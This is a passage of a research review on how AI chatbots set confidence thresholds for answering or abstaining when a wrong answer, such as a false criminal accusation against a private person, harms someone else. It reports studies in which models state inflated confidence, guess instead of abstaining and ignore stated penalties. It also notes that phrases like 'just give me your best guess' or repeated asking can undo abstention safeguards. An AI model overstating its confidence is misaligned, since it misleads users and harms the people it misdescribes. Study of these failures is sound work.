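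Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested the effect of popularity more directly. Ravikumar gave four models a record of what a user had watched, bought or visited, asked them to recommend ten more items and rate their confidence, and then checked whether those items were in the catalogue. Almost all the films were, but about half the toys were not. Across the three catalogues, the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%, while the models' average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%.

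Ravikumar also compared users by the popularity of an item that each had chosen but the models hadn't been shown. For toys, 52.1% of Mistral Large's recommendations were in the catalogue when the user's choice was popular, compared with 28.2% when it was unpopular. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 50.0% and 40.0%. Each model's average confidence was essentially the same for both groups of users.

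A threshold on confidence barely reduced the share of invented items. Ravikumar tested four settings for each model and catalogue, each chosen to keep between 80% and 95% of the real items. Across the 48 results, the largest reduction was 1.65 percentage points and the median was 0.02 points, while the share rose in 18 cases. The settings were mild, but a confidence score that cleanly separated real items from invented ones would have removed all the invented items while keeping at least 80% of the real ones.

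The wording of the confidence question may explain part of this failure. Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed. A prompt that referred explicitly to the catalogue reduced the share of businesses that Llama invented from 12.9% to 1.5%, although it also changed which businesses the model recommended. The same change lowered Claude's confidence from 67% to 53% even as its accuracy rose. An operator should therefore ask for the probability that a particular claim about Tarrowby is true, and then test whether that probability tracks accuracy.

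The exact figures for toys are also uncertain because another model labelled which items were in the catalogue, and its labels differed from a human's for about 22% of the toys checked. It wrongly included about as many toys as it wrongly left out, so these mistakes can't explain the large difference between toys and films.

### Tests on private people

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, studied a situation closer to Tarrowby's. They showed 303 European Union residents what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, associated with their full names. Each participant chose which details to check and judged whether the model's guesses were correct.

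Overall, 45% of the top guesses were right, but accuracy varied widely by type of detail. The model was right about sex or gender 94% of the time and about eye and hair colour more than 70% of the time, but about occupation only 7% of the time and date of birth 4%. It did much better on details that a model can infer from a name or from the general population than on facts specific to the individual.

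The model was right about 61% of the details that participants had seen or put online and 32% of the rest, but being online did not always help. Of the participants who checked their occupation, 83% said it was available online, yet the model got nearly all of their occupations wrong. A landlord who finds that the chatbot has an applicant's nationality right might wrongly conclude that it will also be right about his career or criminal record.

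Staufer and Morehouse measured confidence by how strongly the model agreed on one value when completing differently worded sentences. GPT-4o's confidence was mostly near the top of the scale for famous people and mostly low for invented people. For the study's participants, who were private people, it was spread across the full range, with peaks at both ends. GPT-4o was therefore nearly as confident in some facts about them as in facts about celebrities.

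Repeated answers could also agree because a model has a default answer. In a separate test of eight models on famous people, many repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" as a phone number. Guesses about which websites a person had an account on had an average confidence of 0.57, but only about 2% were correct. Agreement among repeated answers was the best confidence score in the comparison by Matta and colleagues, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

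These results do not show how often a chatbot would volunteer false information, because the model had to complete a sentence and could not abstain. Some prompts also contained the first two letters of the correct answer, which may have made the task easier. Participants seldom chose the most sensitive details. Only three looked at convictions, and one of them judged the top guess correct.

The results are more reassuring for another sensitive detail, the number of people a participant had killed. Eight participants checked the model's answer, and seven said it was right. The answer was presumably zero, which models also gave for about 80% of the famous people. If a model gives the typical answer when it has no information about Tarrowby, it will usually say that he has no criminal record. False accusations are more likely when something steers it away from that answer, such as a question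 that assumes his guilt, a stereotype linked to his name, or another man's conviction.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions about business, health, law, science, software, and the humanities and social sciences. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer.

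In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. The most knowledgeable model is not necessarily the most likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

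The error rate among the answers a user sees depends on both the guessing rate and how much the model knows. The table shows this for two guessing rates and two levels of knowledge, all chosen for illustration, and counts partial answers as abstentions.

| Guessing rate | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 79 | 12 | 14% |
| 59% | 20 | 47 | 70% |
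| 4% | 79 | 1 | 1% |
| 4% | 20 | 3 | 14% |

A cautious model asked about obscure people can thus have the same selective risk as a bold one asked about familiar subjects. At a selective risk of 14%, and with the penalties assumed for the landlord's question, answering scores about −2 points on average, while abstaining scores −0.5. Even a guessing rate of 4% might be too high for Tarrowby.

None of the six subject areas covers private people. The guessing rate doesn't depend on the size of the harm, and the net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Falsely saying that someone was convicted of a crime would count the same as giving a wrong date in a company's history. The headline figures don't show whether the models were less confident on the questions they got wrong.

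### Web search and shared names

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In the PopQA study, retrieved text helped most with less popular subjects, so search should improve answers about Tarrowby more than answers about a celebrity. But Li and Shi point out that a model still relies on its memory before it searches and when it doesn't search. Kalai and colleagues add that some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, will remain impossible to find.

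Search can also replace an invented fact with a true one about the wrong person, as happened to Ashley MacIsaac. Suppose the chatbot finds a genuine court record for an Edmund Tarrowby, a name shared by four men in the country. Without further information, there is only a 25% chance that the record is the applicant's, however reliable the court's website is. If the year of birth also matches, and each of the other men has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing it, the probability rises to 94%, just above the full-cost threshold. A matching full date of birth would make it almost certain that the record is his.

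The usual confidence scores could easily fail to detect that a source describes the wrong person. If the chatbot answers 16 times and reads the same court record each time, all 16 answers may state that the applicant has a conviction, and the citation will be genuine, even if the record is about someone else. The operator needs a separate estimate of the probability that the source describes the right person.

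Such estimates can be difficult for models even when they have more evidence than a name. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, asked two Claude models whether 372 pairs of similar author names referred to the same person. The models received details such as paper titles, journals and shared co-authors, and could answer "same", "different" or "unsure". They gave the same answer for only 42% of the pairs. Both answered "same" with at least 80% confidence for seven pairs, but they were wrong about one of these, Kim Jeongheon and Kim Jaeik, who are different people with shared co-authors.

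These were deliberately borderline cases, and seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate. But the mistake shows that agreement between two models isn't independent confirmation when the same clue misleads both. If two men called Tarrowby once lived on the same street, the address could mislead two models in the same way. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), which tested how well models recall researchers' co-authors, also warns that models may merge people with common names.

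*mimeo* (2026) describes a program that checks a named expert's identity before collecting their public work. It runs one web search and asks a model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user picks one, or the program stops if no user is available. The landlord's chatbot could do the same. But a check for notable people would miss four private men with the same name, so the chatbot should ask for a date of birth even when it finds only one Edmund Tarrowby.

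### The same threshold for a well-known and a rare name

Suppose the chatbot is 95% confident that an applicant has a record, and its threshold is 93%. Such answers are correct 95% of the time for well-known people but only 70% of the time for rare names. The parameters are the same as before (b = 1, u = 1, a = 0.5, h = 20).

| | Well-known name | Rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% |
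| Actual accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Average value of an answer to the landlord | +0.90 | +0.40 |
| Average harm to the person named | 1 | 6 |
| Total value of answering | −0.10 | −5.60 |
| Total value of abstaining | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With this threshold, the chatbot answers both questions. This is the right decision for the well-known name, because answering scores −0.10 and abstaining scores −0.50. For the rare name, answering scores 5.1 points worse than abstaining, and the person named faces six times as much expected harm as the well-known person.

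An overall accuracy check could miss the problem. If 95 of 100 answers concern well-known people and five concern rarely mentioned people, average accuracy is 93.75%, above the threshold, and the average value of an answer is −0.375, so answering appears better than abstaining. Yet the five rarely mentioned people bear 24% of the expected harm.

The 70% figure is only an illustration, since none of these tests measured the accuracy of confident accusations against private people. A much smaller gap would still matter, because overstating accuracy by two percentage points at 95% stated confidence puts actual accuracy below the full-cost threshold of 93.2%. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by nine points on average, although the gap could differ for answers given at 95% confidence.

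Raising the threshold for everyone would be a poor solution. At 96%, the chatbot would withhold both answers, including the useful one about the well-known person, and would still accuse people with rare names whenever it was wrongly 97% confident. A separate threshold for rare names would work better if confidence still partly predicts accuracy for them. If confidence barely predicts accuracy, as in the recommender test, the chatbot should accuse people with rare names only when it has a reliable source and has confirmed their identity.

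The operator also has to determine which names are rare. Counting how often a name appears online can overstate how well known a person is, because the count includes pages about everyone with that name. If a footballer were also called Edmund Tarrowby, the applicant would appear to be well known, and the chatbot would apply the looser threshold to him.

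## Experiments on whether language models follow a stated cost of error

An operator who has chosen a threshold for accusations against people like Tarrowby must still make the chatbot follow it. The operator can state the threshold in the prompt, train the model to abstain when the cost of an error is high, or use separate software to withhold any answer whose confidence score is too low. Researchers have tried prompting on several frontier models, but the training experiments all used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The questions came from trivia, mathematics, logic puzzles and examinations, where the right answer is easy to check.

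### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a scoring rule to each question. A correct answer earned 1 point, an error earned 0 and an abstention earned t points, so the best policy was to answer only when the chance of being right was above t. They set t at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which is equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error when a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

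In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores at the 50% threshold, where an error loses 1 point. Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.22 when it did, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18. But at the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

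If a system answers a share c of the questions and gets a share q of those answers right, its score at threshold t is

c(q − t)/(1 − t).

This is negative only when q is below t, so more than one in ten of each model's answers was wrong at the 90% threshold. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, which would mean that the models applied the threshold to inflated estimates of their own accuracy. But a model whose decisions to answer depended little on the threshold could get the same score.

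Results improved when the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. At the 50% threshold, this check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it also helped at the higher thresholds. Like other methods based on agreement, though, it misses a mistake that the model makes both times.

Telling a model never to abstain works very well. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions under an ordinary prompt, but only 1.5% when the prompt gave no credit for abstaining and asked for a best guess. Its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the operator relies on a prompt to protect Tarrowby, a landlord who adds "just give me your best guess" might undo much of that protection.

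### Stating only the penalty

Models changed their behaviour much less when the prompt gave the size of the penalty and left them to work out the threshold. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, medical and science questions. They told the models that an error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked them to maximise their expected score. A penalty of 100 calls for a threshold of 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and higher penalties made almost no difference.

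Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern with a test they named RiskEval. They tested models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty grew, which is correct, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't change the chance of making one. But their decisions about whether to answer should have changed and hardly did. Telling the models to base those decisions on their stated confidence had a negligible effect.

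Language models seem able to do the arithmetic that a stated cost of error requires, even when they don't act on it. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a set of hard science questions. A correct answer earned nothing, a wrong one lost a point and a refusal lost nothing, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers presented the same choice as a gamble with no science question, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

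Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate prompts, one for the answer, one for the confidence and one for the decision. This raised scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. In one setting, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which implies answering only when confidence is above 89%. The average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still much worse than the zero a model would get by refusing every question. Listing the same steps within one prompt brought no consistent improvement.

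Kalai and colleagues may have seen a clearer response than Mohamadi and colleagues because Kalai's prompts stated the threshold as a percentage, so the models didn't have to derive it. The two teams also used different models and questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. An operator loses nothing by converting the penalty in advance and writing "93%" instead of a penalty of 13.7 points.

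### Confidence does affect abstention

A model could abstain because a question looks hard, without estimating its own accuracy. To test this, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, then added a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence, measured before the fifth option was added, predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. The model became more likely to abstain than to answer when its calibrated confidence fell below about 77%.

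This was a gradual tendency rather than a strict cut-off. GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right. If it had answered only when its calibrated confidence was above 77%, at least 77% of its answers should have been correct.

The researchers tested cause and effect directly by altering the confidence-related signals inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they pushed the signals towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence.

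Kumaran and colleagues also stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but often at the wrong point. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should never have abstained at that threshold. The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt written for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

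Announced payoffs can still make a model more selective about which questions it answers. *I-CALM* (2026) combines them with a request for stated confidence and instructions that favour truthful answers. Removing the payoffs raised the share of questions answered from 56% to 76%, and the error rate among those answers from 36% to 43%. Per 100 questions, the payoffs had therefore prevented 12 or 13 wrong answers, but also 7 or 8 correct ones. That trade is useful, though more than a third of the answers given with payoffs were still wrong.

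### Telling caution from compliance

A model may abstain often because the prompt contains the word "abstain". Moon separated this effect from that of a stated scoring rule in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts had no scoring rule, and others stated the rule of Kalai and colleagues at one of several thresholds. Moon tried each prompt with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

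| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise. An operator who saw only the 91% figure might think the model was following a strict threshold, when it would have abstained about as often under a lax one.

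The line names a way of abstaining and also restricts the form of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate these effects. Results from two other prompts suggest that naming the option matters more. Asking for a brief reply lowered abstention at the 75% threshold to 9%, while permitting abstention without stating a threshold produced an abstention rate of 55%.

In one of several further tests of compliance, Moon checked whether models that declined a question at a 50% threshold also declined it at 90%, as they should if their confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the stated threshold. Without the added line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version did so on 40.1%. These reversals aren't conclusive, because the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, but they would make a threshold hard to rely on.

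In another test, the model did not have to estimate its confidence. The prompt showed the model its earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. Moon measured how much the decision changed between thresholds in cases like this, and subtracted any change in cases where the decision should be the same under both. Perfect compliance scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

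Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Passing a test that supplies the probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will apply the threshold in Tarrowby's case, where nobody supplies them.

Moon also compared the questions the models declined with those that a cut-off based on P(True) would have declined at the same coverage. The models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions. This result is fragile because it varied widely between models and changed with the grading method.

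The models' abstention rate may have stayed flat at 92% because they estimated that nearly all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, in which case they should decline them at every threshold. But the final version of one model, OLMo 3, declined 483 of the 500 questions and got 32% of those right when it had to answer, so even if it was following the rule, its estimates were poor. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase, although abstention rose by no more than 3.4 points in four other models that declined only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place.

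These results don't carry over directly to the largest models, since Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters and Kalai and colleagues found that frontier models did respond to the threshold. But like the smaller models, the frontier models gave answers at strict thresholds that were wrong too often.

### Training a model to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the weak effect of prompts to earlier training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a problem, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never earns less than "I don't know". They changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a chosen penalty for an error.

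They first trained a separate copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for each penalty, using logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, it answered fewer than 2% of all the puzzles wrong, and it abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to below 1%, but at 20 the model abstained on everything. The landlord's question requires a penalty of about 13.7, which is between 10, the highest penalty that worked, and 20.

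A model with 4 billion parameters gave similar results on competition mathematics. Without a penalty, it got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34.4%. If each error subtracts 10 points, the first version loses about 25 points per 100 problems and the second gains about 35.

Training a model for each penalty is expensive, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but raising it from 0 to 10 increased the abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. Another model, trained only on the average penalty of 3.6, performed slightly better than the one given the penalty in each prompt. The mixed training seems to have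 taught the model a single, intermediate level of caution.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a similar difficulty with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. Given a threshold in the prompt, the original model answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The most successful of four training methods reduced the share of questions answered to 27.6% and the error rate to 22.1%. But raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the share answered by only 2.0 points. The same change lowered it by 2.2 points in a control group trained with a reward that assumed a 75% threshold whatever the prompt said. The comparisons between training methods were inconclusive because the results varied too much across three repetitions.

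One possible cause is that such training compares the model's replies to the same question with one another. In this study a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned 0, so a correct answer scored exactly 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold. If the model answers in all eight of its attempts at a question, t therefore cancels out. The threshold affects learning directly only when some attempts are answers and others are abstentions.

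Moon instead trained OLMo 3 on examples of the right decision at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which wasn't in the training data, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. A later version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

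A small change to the prompt could disrupt abstention in both versions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first version's coverage at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%, and it had the same effect on the later version. Landlords often want short replies, so an innocent request could remove the protection that the training had given Tarrowby.

An operator could avoid relying on a model to read a threshold from the prompt by training separate models, such as a strict one for allegations of crime and a looser one for everyday questions. Mohamadi and colleagues propose that when a strict model abstains, the question should pass to successively less cautious models until one answers. This recovers many correct answers in mathematics, but for an accusation against Tarrowby it would replace the strict threshold with the loosest one in the chain.

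Asking the same model again has a similar effect. On the logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained 19.5% of the time on its first attempt, but only 0.5% of the time when it could try up to 64 times and stop at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong or unusable replies rose from about 3% to 7%. A landlord can repeat a question without the operator's help. To prevent this, the operator would have to store the first decision and apply it to later requests about the same person.

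### Applying the threshold outside the model

Software that compares a confidence score with a threshold doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. If the answers and scores stay the same, raising the threshold can never produce more answers. The operator can also change the threshold without retraining anything. Whether the answers are accurate enough depends on the score.

Moon tested this with the same 12 small models. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the P(True) score of each model's best answer into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The table compares this method with the prompt that contained the "I abstain" line.

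| Threshold | Coverage with the prompt | Accuracy of those answers | Coverage with the outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The prompt produced nearly the same results at every threshold, while the outside method became more selective as the threshold rose. At 50%, the outside method clearly scored better because it gave many more useful answers. At 75%, the difference in score was too small to tell which method was better. At 90%, both scores were close to what a model would get by always abstaining. These small models had few answers that deserved 90% confidence, and no method of enforcing the threshold could increase that number.

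The calibration and evaluation questions in this test came from the same two sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA alone and applied the result to PopQA, the method failed at the 75% threshold. It answered 29% of the questions and scored below always abstaining, which means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right. It also scored worse than the prompt. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the method was too cautious but did no harm. An operator who calibrates on well-known people and then applies the threshold to Tarrowby risks the kind of failure seen on PopQA.

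A better confidence score helps, but it doesn't remove this problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested a separate copy of Qwen3-14B trained only to judge whether proposed answers were correct. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, this judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with the original model's calibrated P(True) score, and lowered the error rate among the questions answered from 23.0% to 14.5%.

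At the 85% threshold, the original score released two of 2,000 answers, while the trained judge released 20.9% of them with an error rate of 11.3%, below the 15% that the threshold implies. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the same judge released 4.3% of the answers at that threshold, and 33.8% of those were wrong. Its average score on NQ-Open was higher than the original model's but lower than the score for always abstaining. Automatic grading had rejected some correct answers, and a partial human review brought the judge's score close to zero but not above it.

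Calibration may need only a few hundred labelled examples. For the released version of OLMo 3, Moon found that the method beat always abstaining at the 75% threshold with 200 labelled questions, but not with 100. At the 90% threshold, it scored slightly below always abstaining even with all 2,540 available questions.

Outside thresholds have been tested less on leading commercial models. Wang and colleagues applied the correct cut-off to the confidence that ten models stated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. At penalties of 10 points or more, this improved every model's average score, but all ten averages stayed below zero because the stated confidence was too high for the rule to work. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 50 percentage points.

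Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 questions about common misconceptions. For each question, the model listed the facts it needed and rated its confidence in each one. The system let it answer only if the average rating reached a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5 the models answered 94.5% of the questions, and at 0.8 they still answered 93.7%. At 0.9 they answered 87.6%, and 89.7% of those answers were correct, compared with 86.9% when the models had to answer every question.

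The models in Şenol's system rarely gave average ratings below 0.8, so changing the abstention threshold has most of its effect above that level. At a threshold of 0.9, about 69% of abstentions withheld a correct answer. An operator could still use these ratings, but would need to calibrate them before treating 0.93 as a 93% chance of being right.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

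Abstention training can look better than an outside threshold because the training also improves the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated these effects. Let r₀ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and c its coverage after it starts abstaining. Let G be the net number of answers that training corrects, as a share of the questions still answered, and let D be the share of abstentions on which the original answer was wrong. The error rate among the remaining answers is

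r₀/c − G − D(1 − c)/c.

Suppose a chatbot gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, then abstains on 40 questions, including 30 it had first gotten wrong. D is 0.75, and 10 errors remain among 60 answers, a rate of 16.7%. If training also turns three of those errors into correct answers, G is 0.05 and the rate falls to 11.7%. That further drop comes from answering more questions correctly, and the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

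Zhang and colleagues applied this analysis to TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, penalises errors and treats abstentions as neutral. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer. An external threshold based on how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning achieved 84.6% at the same coverage. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

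They therefore trained the models for accuracy alone, then filtered the answers with a small classifier based on the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other forms of abstention training. Its error rate was lower than TruthRL's in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The clearer benefit was that the operator could adjust one trained model to any coverage.

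TruthRL offered much less control, even with retraining. The researchers trained three versions with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error, and −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for abstaining. These abstention rewards correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 points across the three versions.

Mohamadi and colleagues' separately trained models showed a much wider range, and they beat a threshold on stated confidence when errors were heavily penalised. The penalties went up to 20 points on puzzles and 10 on mathematics, whereas the strictest TruthRL setting was equivalent to a penalty of 3. The comparison also relied on stated confidence, while Zhang and colleagues' classifier had access to the model's internal activity. Specialised training may therefore still be worthwhile at very strict thresholds. For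 an operator who needs thresholds of 93% for accusations and 25% for job titles, a threshold applied outside the model is easier to adjust and audit, provided its calibration holds for the people concerned.

### Who bears the loss

The scoring rules in these experiments express the cost of an error in points and don't name a third party who bears it. Wu and colleagues tell the model that it gains or loses the points itself. A limited search found no experiment that keeps the size of the loss constant and varies only whether the user or a third party bears it.

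The closest example is a prompt in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), which warns the model that the person asking will be "imprisoned and fined" if it makes mistakes. The cost therefore falls on the user, not on someone else. A milder version mentions "extreme negative impacts" without specifying who would suffer them. The stronger prompt also includes repeated warnings and a request to answer only when very confident, so a difference in results between the two couldn't show that identifying the victim affected the model's answers.

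A direct test could use the landlord's numbers. In one prompt, a wrong answer would take 1 point from the user and 20 from the person named in the question. In the other, it would take all 21 points from the user. The prompts would otherwise be identical, with 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 0.5 for an abstention. A model that counts the absent person's harm in full should use a threshold of 0.93 for both prompts, while one that ignores it should use 0.25 for the first and 0.93 for the second. A threshold between those two values for the first prompt would give the model's w.

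The test would also need a third prompt, in which a wrong answer loses the user 1 point and harms nobody else. A model that ignores the size of penalties, as many did in the experiments by Mohamadi and Wang, would behave the same way under all three prompts. Without the third prompt, a researcher could mistake this behavior for equal concern for the user and the absent person.

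## Ratings and surveys of how harmful different errors are

The 20 points of harm for Tarrowby are invented, so an operator setting a real threshold needs a better figure. Researchers have ranked wrong answers by how harmful they seem, and pollsters have asked the public to compare false accusations with missed ones. These studies measured different things depending on whose harm the raters had in mind.

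### Comparing questions four at a time

Lei and colleagues derived their version of the threshold formula for UtilityBench, a test that gives each of its 15,000 questions its own cost of error. Half of the questions have known answers and come from 17 existing tests of subjects such as medicine, law and coding. The other half leave out necessary information or contradict themselves, so the right response is to decline.

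The judges, language models from several companies, saw four questions at a time and picked the one where an error would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. They compared questions because few people could say how many points to deduct for a wrong answer about hand tremors, but most could say whether it is worse than a wrong answer about cocktails. At least two models judged each of 18,750 sets, and more joined in when the first two disagreed. They were told to assume that "an ordinary adult relies on" the wrong answer and to consider the harm that would plausibly follow.

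Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns many comparisons into a single scale. It gives each question i a score ηᵢ, chosen so that the chance of judges picking question i over question j as the more harmful is close to

exp(ηᵢ)/(exp(ηᵢ) + exp(ηⱼ)).

If m is the median score, the cost of a wrong answer to question i is

Lᵢ = 2·exp(ηᵢ − m).

The median question therefore has a cost of 2, meaning a wrong answer loses twice what a right one earns. The costs range from 0.07 to 105 and average 5.1.

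One question, close to Tarrowby's situation, describes two women, Grace Nguyen and Heather Weber, approaching a man in a bar. The task is to identify which of them was a prostitute. Nothing in the question points to either woman, so naming one is a baseless accusation. That error has a cost of 4.41, slightly less than the 4.77 for a wrong definition of hearsay and much less than the 14.56 for recommending a treatment for hand tremors without enough information.

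This ranking makes sense if the judges were thinking about the person who relies on the answer. A patient who takes the wrong drug may suffer badly, whereas someone who believes a false story about Grace Nguyen loses very little. The judges may also have thought the names were made up, and one example can't show which explanation is right. But L is a single number that doesn't separate the user's loss from anyone else's, so an operator can't extract h from it. Measuring h would require the judges to make each comparison twice, once for harm to the user and once for harm to everyone else.

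### Why the costs are hard to use as harms

The ratio between two fitted costs measures how consistently the judges ranked one error above the other. The tremor question's cost is 3.3 times the accusation's, so judges comparing the two would pick the tremor question as worse about 77% of the time. The harm isn't necessarily 3.3 times as great. If every judge agreed that a false report of burglary was slightly worse than a false report of shoplifting, the fitted cost of the first could be many times that of the second.

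Lei and colleagues also chose the overall scale of the costs. They set the median at 2 because psychologists have found that people mind losing money about twice as much as they enjoy gaining it. With the landlord's cost of 0.5 for an abstention, the accusation's cost of 4.41 gives a threshold of 72%. If the median were 10, the same comparisons would give the accusation a cost of 22 and a threshold of 93%.

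To check the judges against people, 25 master's and doctoral students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way, with three students judging each set of four. The Spearman correlation between the students' ranking and the models' was 0.71, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. Broad differences between sources, such as medical and general-knowledge tests, do not fully explain the agreement. When Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores within each source 9,999 times, no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71.

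The two groups agree fairly well on which errors are worse. But squaring every harm value would greatly change the thresholds and leave the Spearman correlation at 0.71, because it compares only the order. The students also worked under the same assumption about an adult who relies on the answer. If that assumption led both groups to overlook the absent person, their rankings could agree and both be wrong.

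### Results for 20 models

UtilityBench gives a model 1 point for a correct answer or for declining a question it should decline. It deducts L points for a wrong answer and 2 points for refusing a question that has an answer. The overall measure, UtilityAUC, resembles the area under a risk-coverage curve. It averages the points as more of the model's responses replace abstentions, starting with the responses the model scores highest, and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best.

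Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. In each prompt, they instructed the model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. The table shows five of the results.

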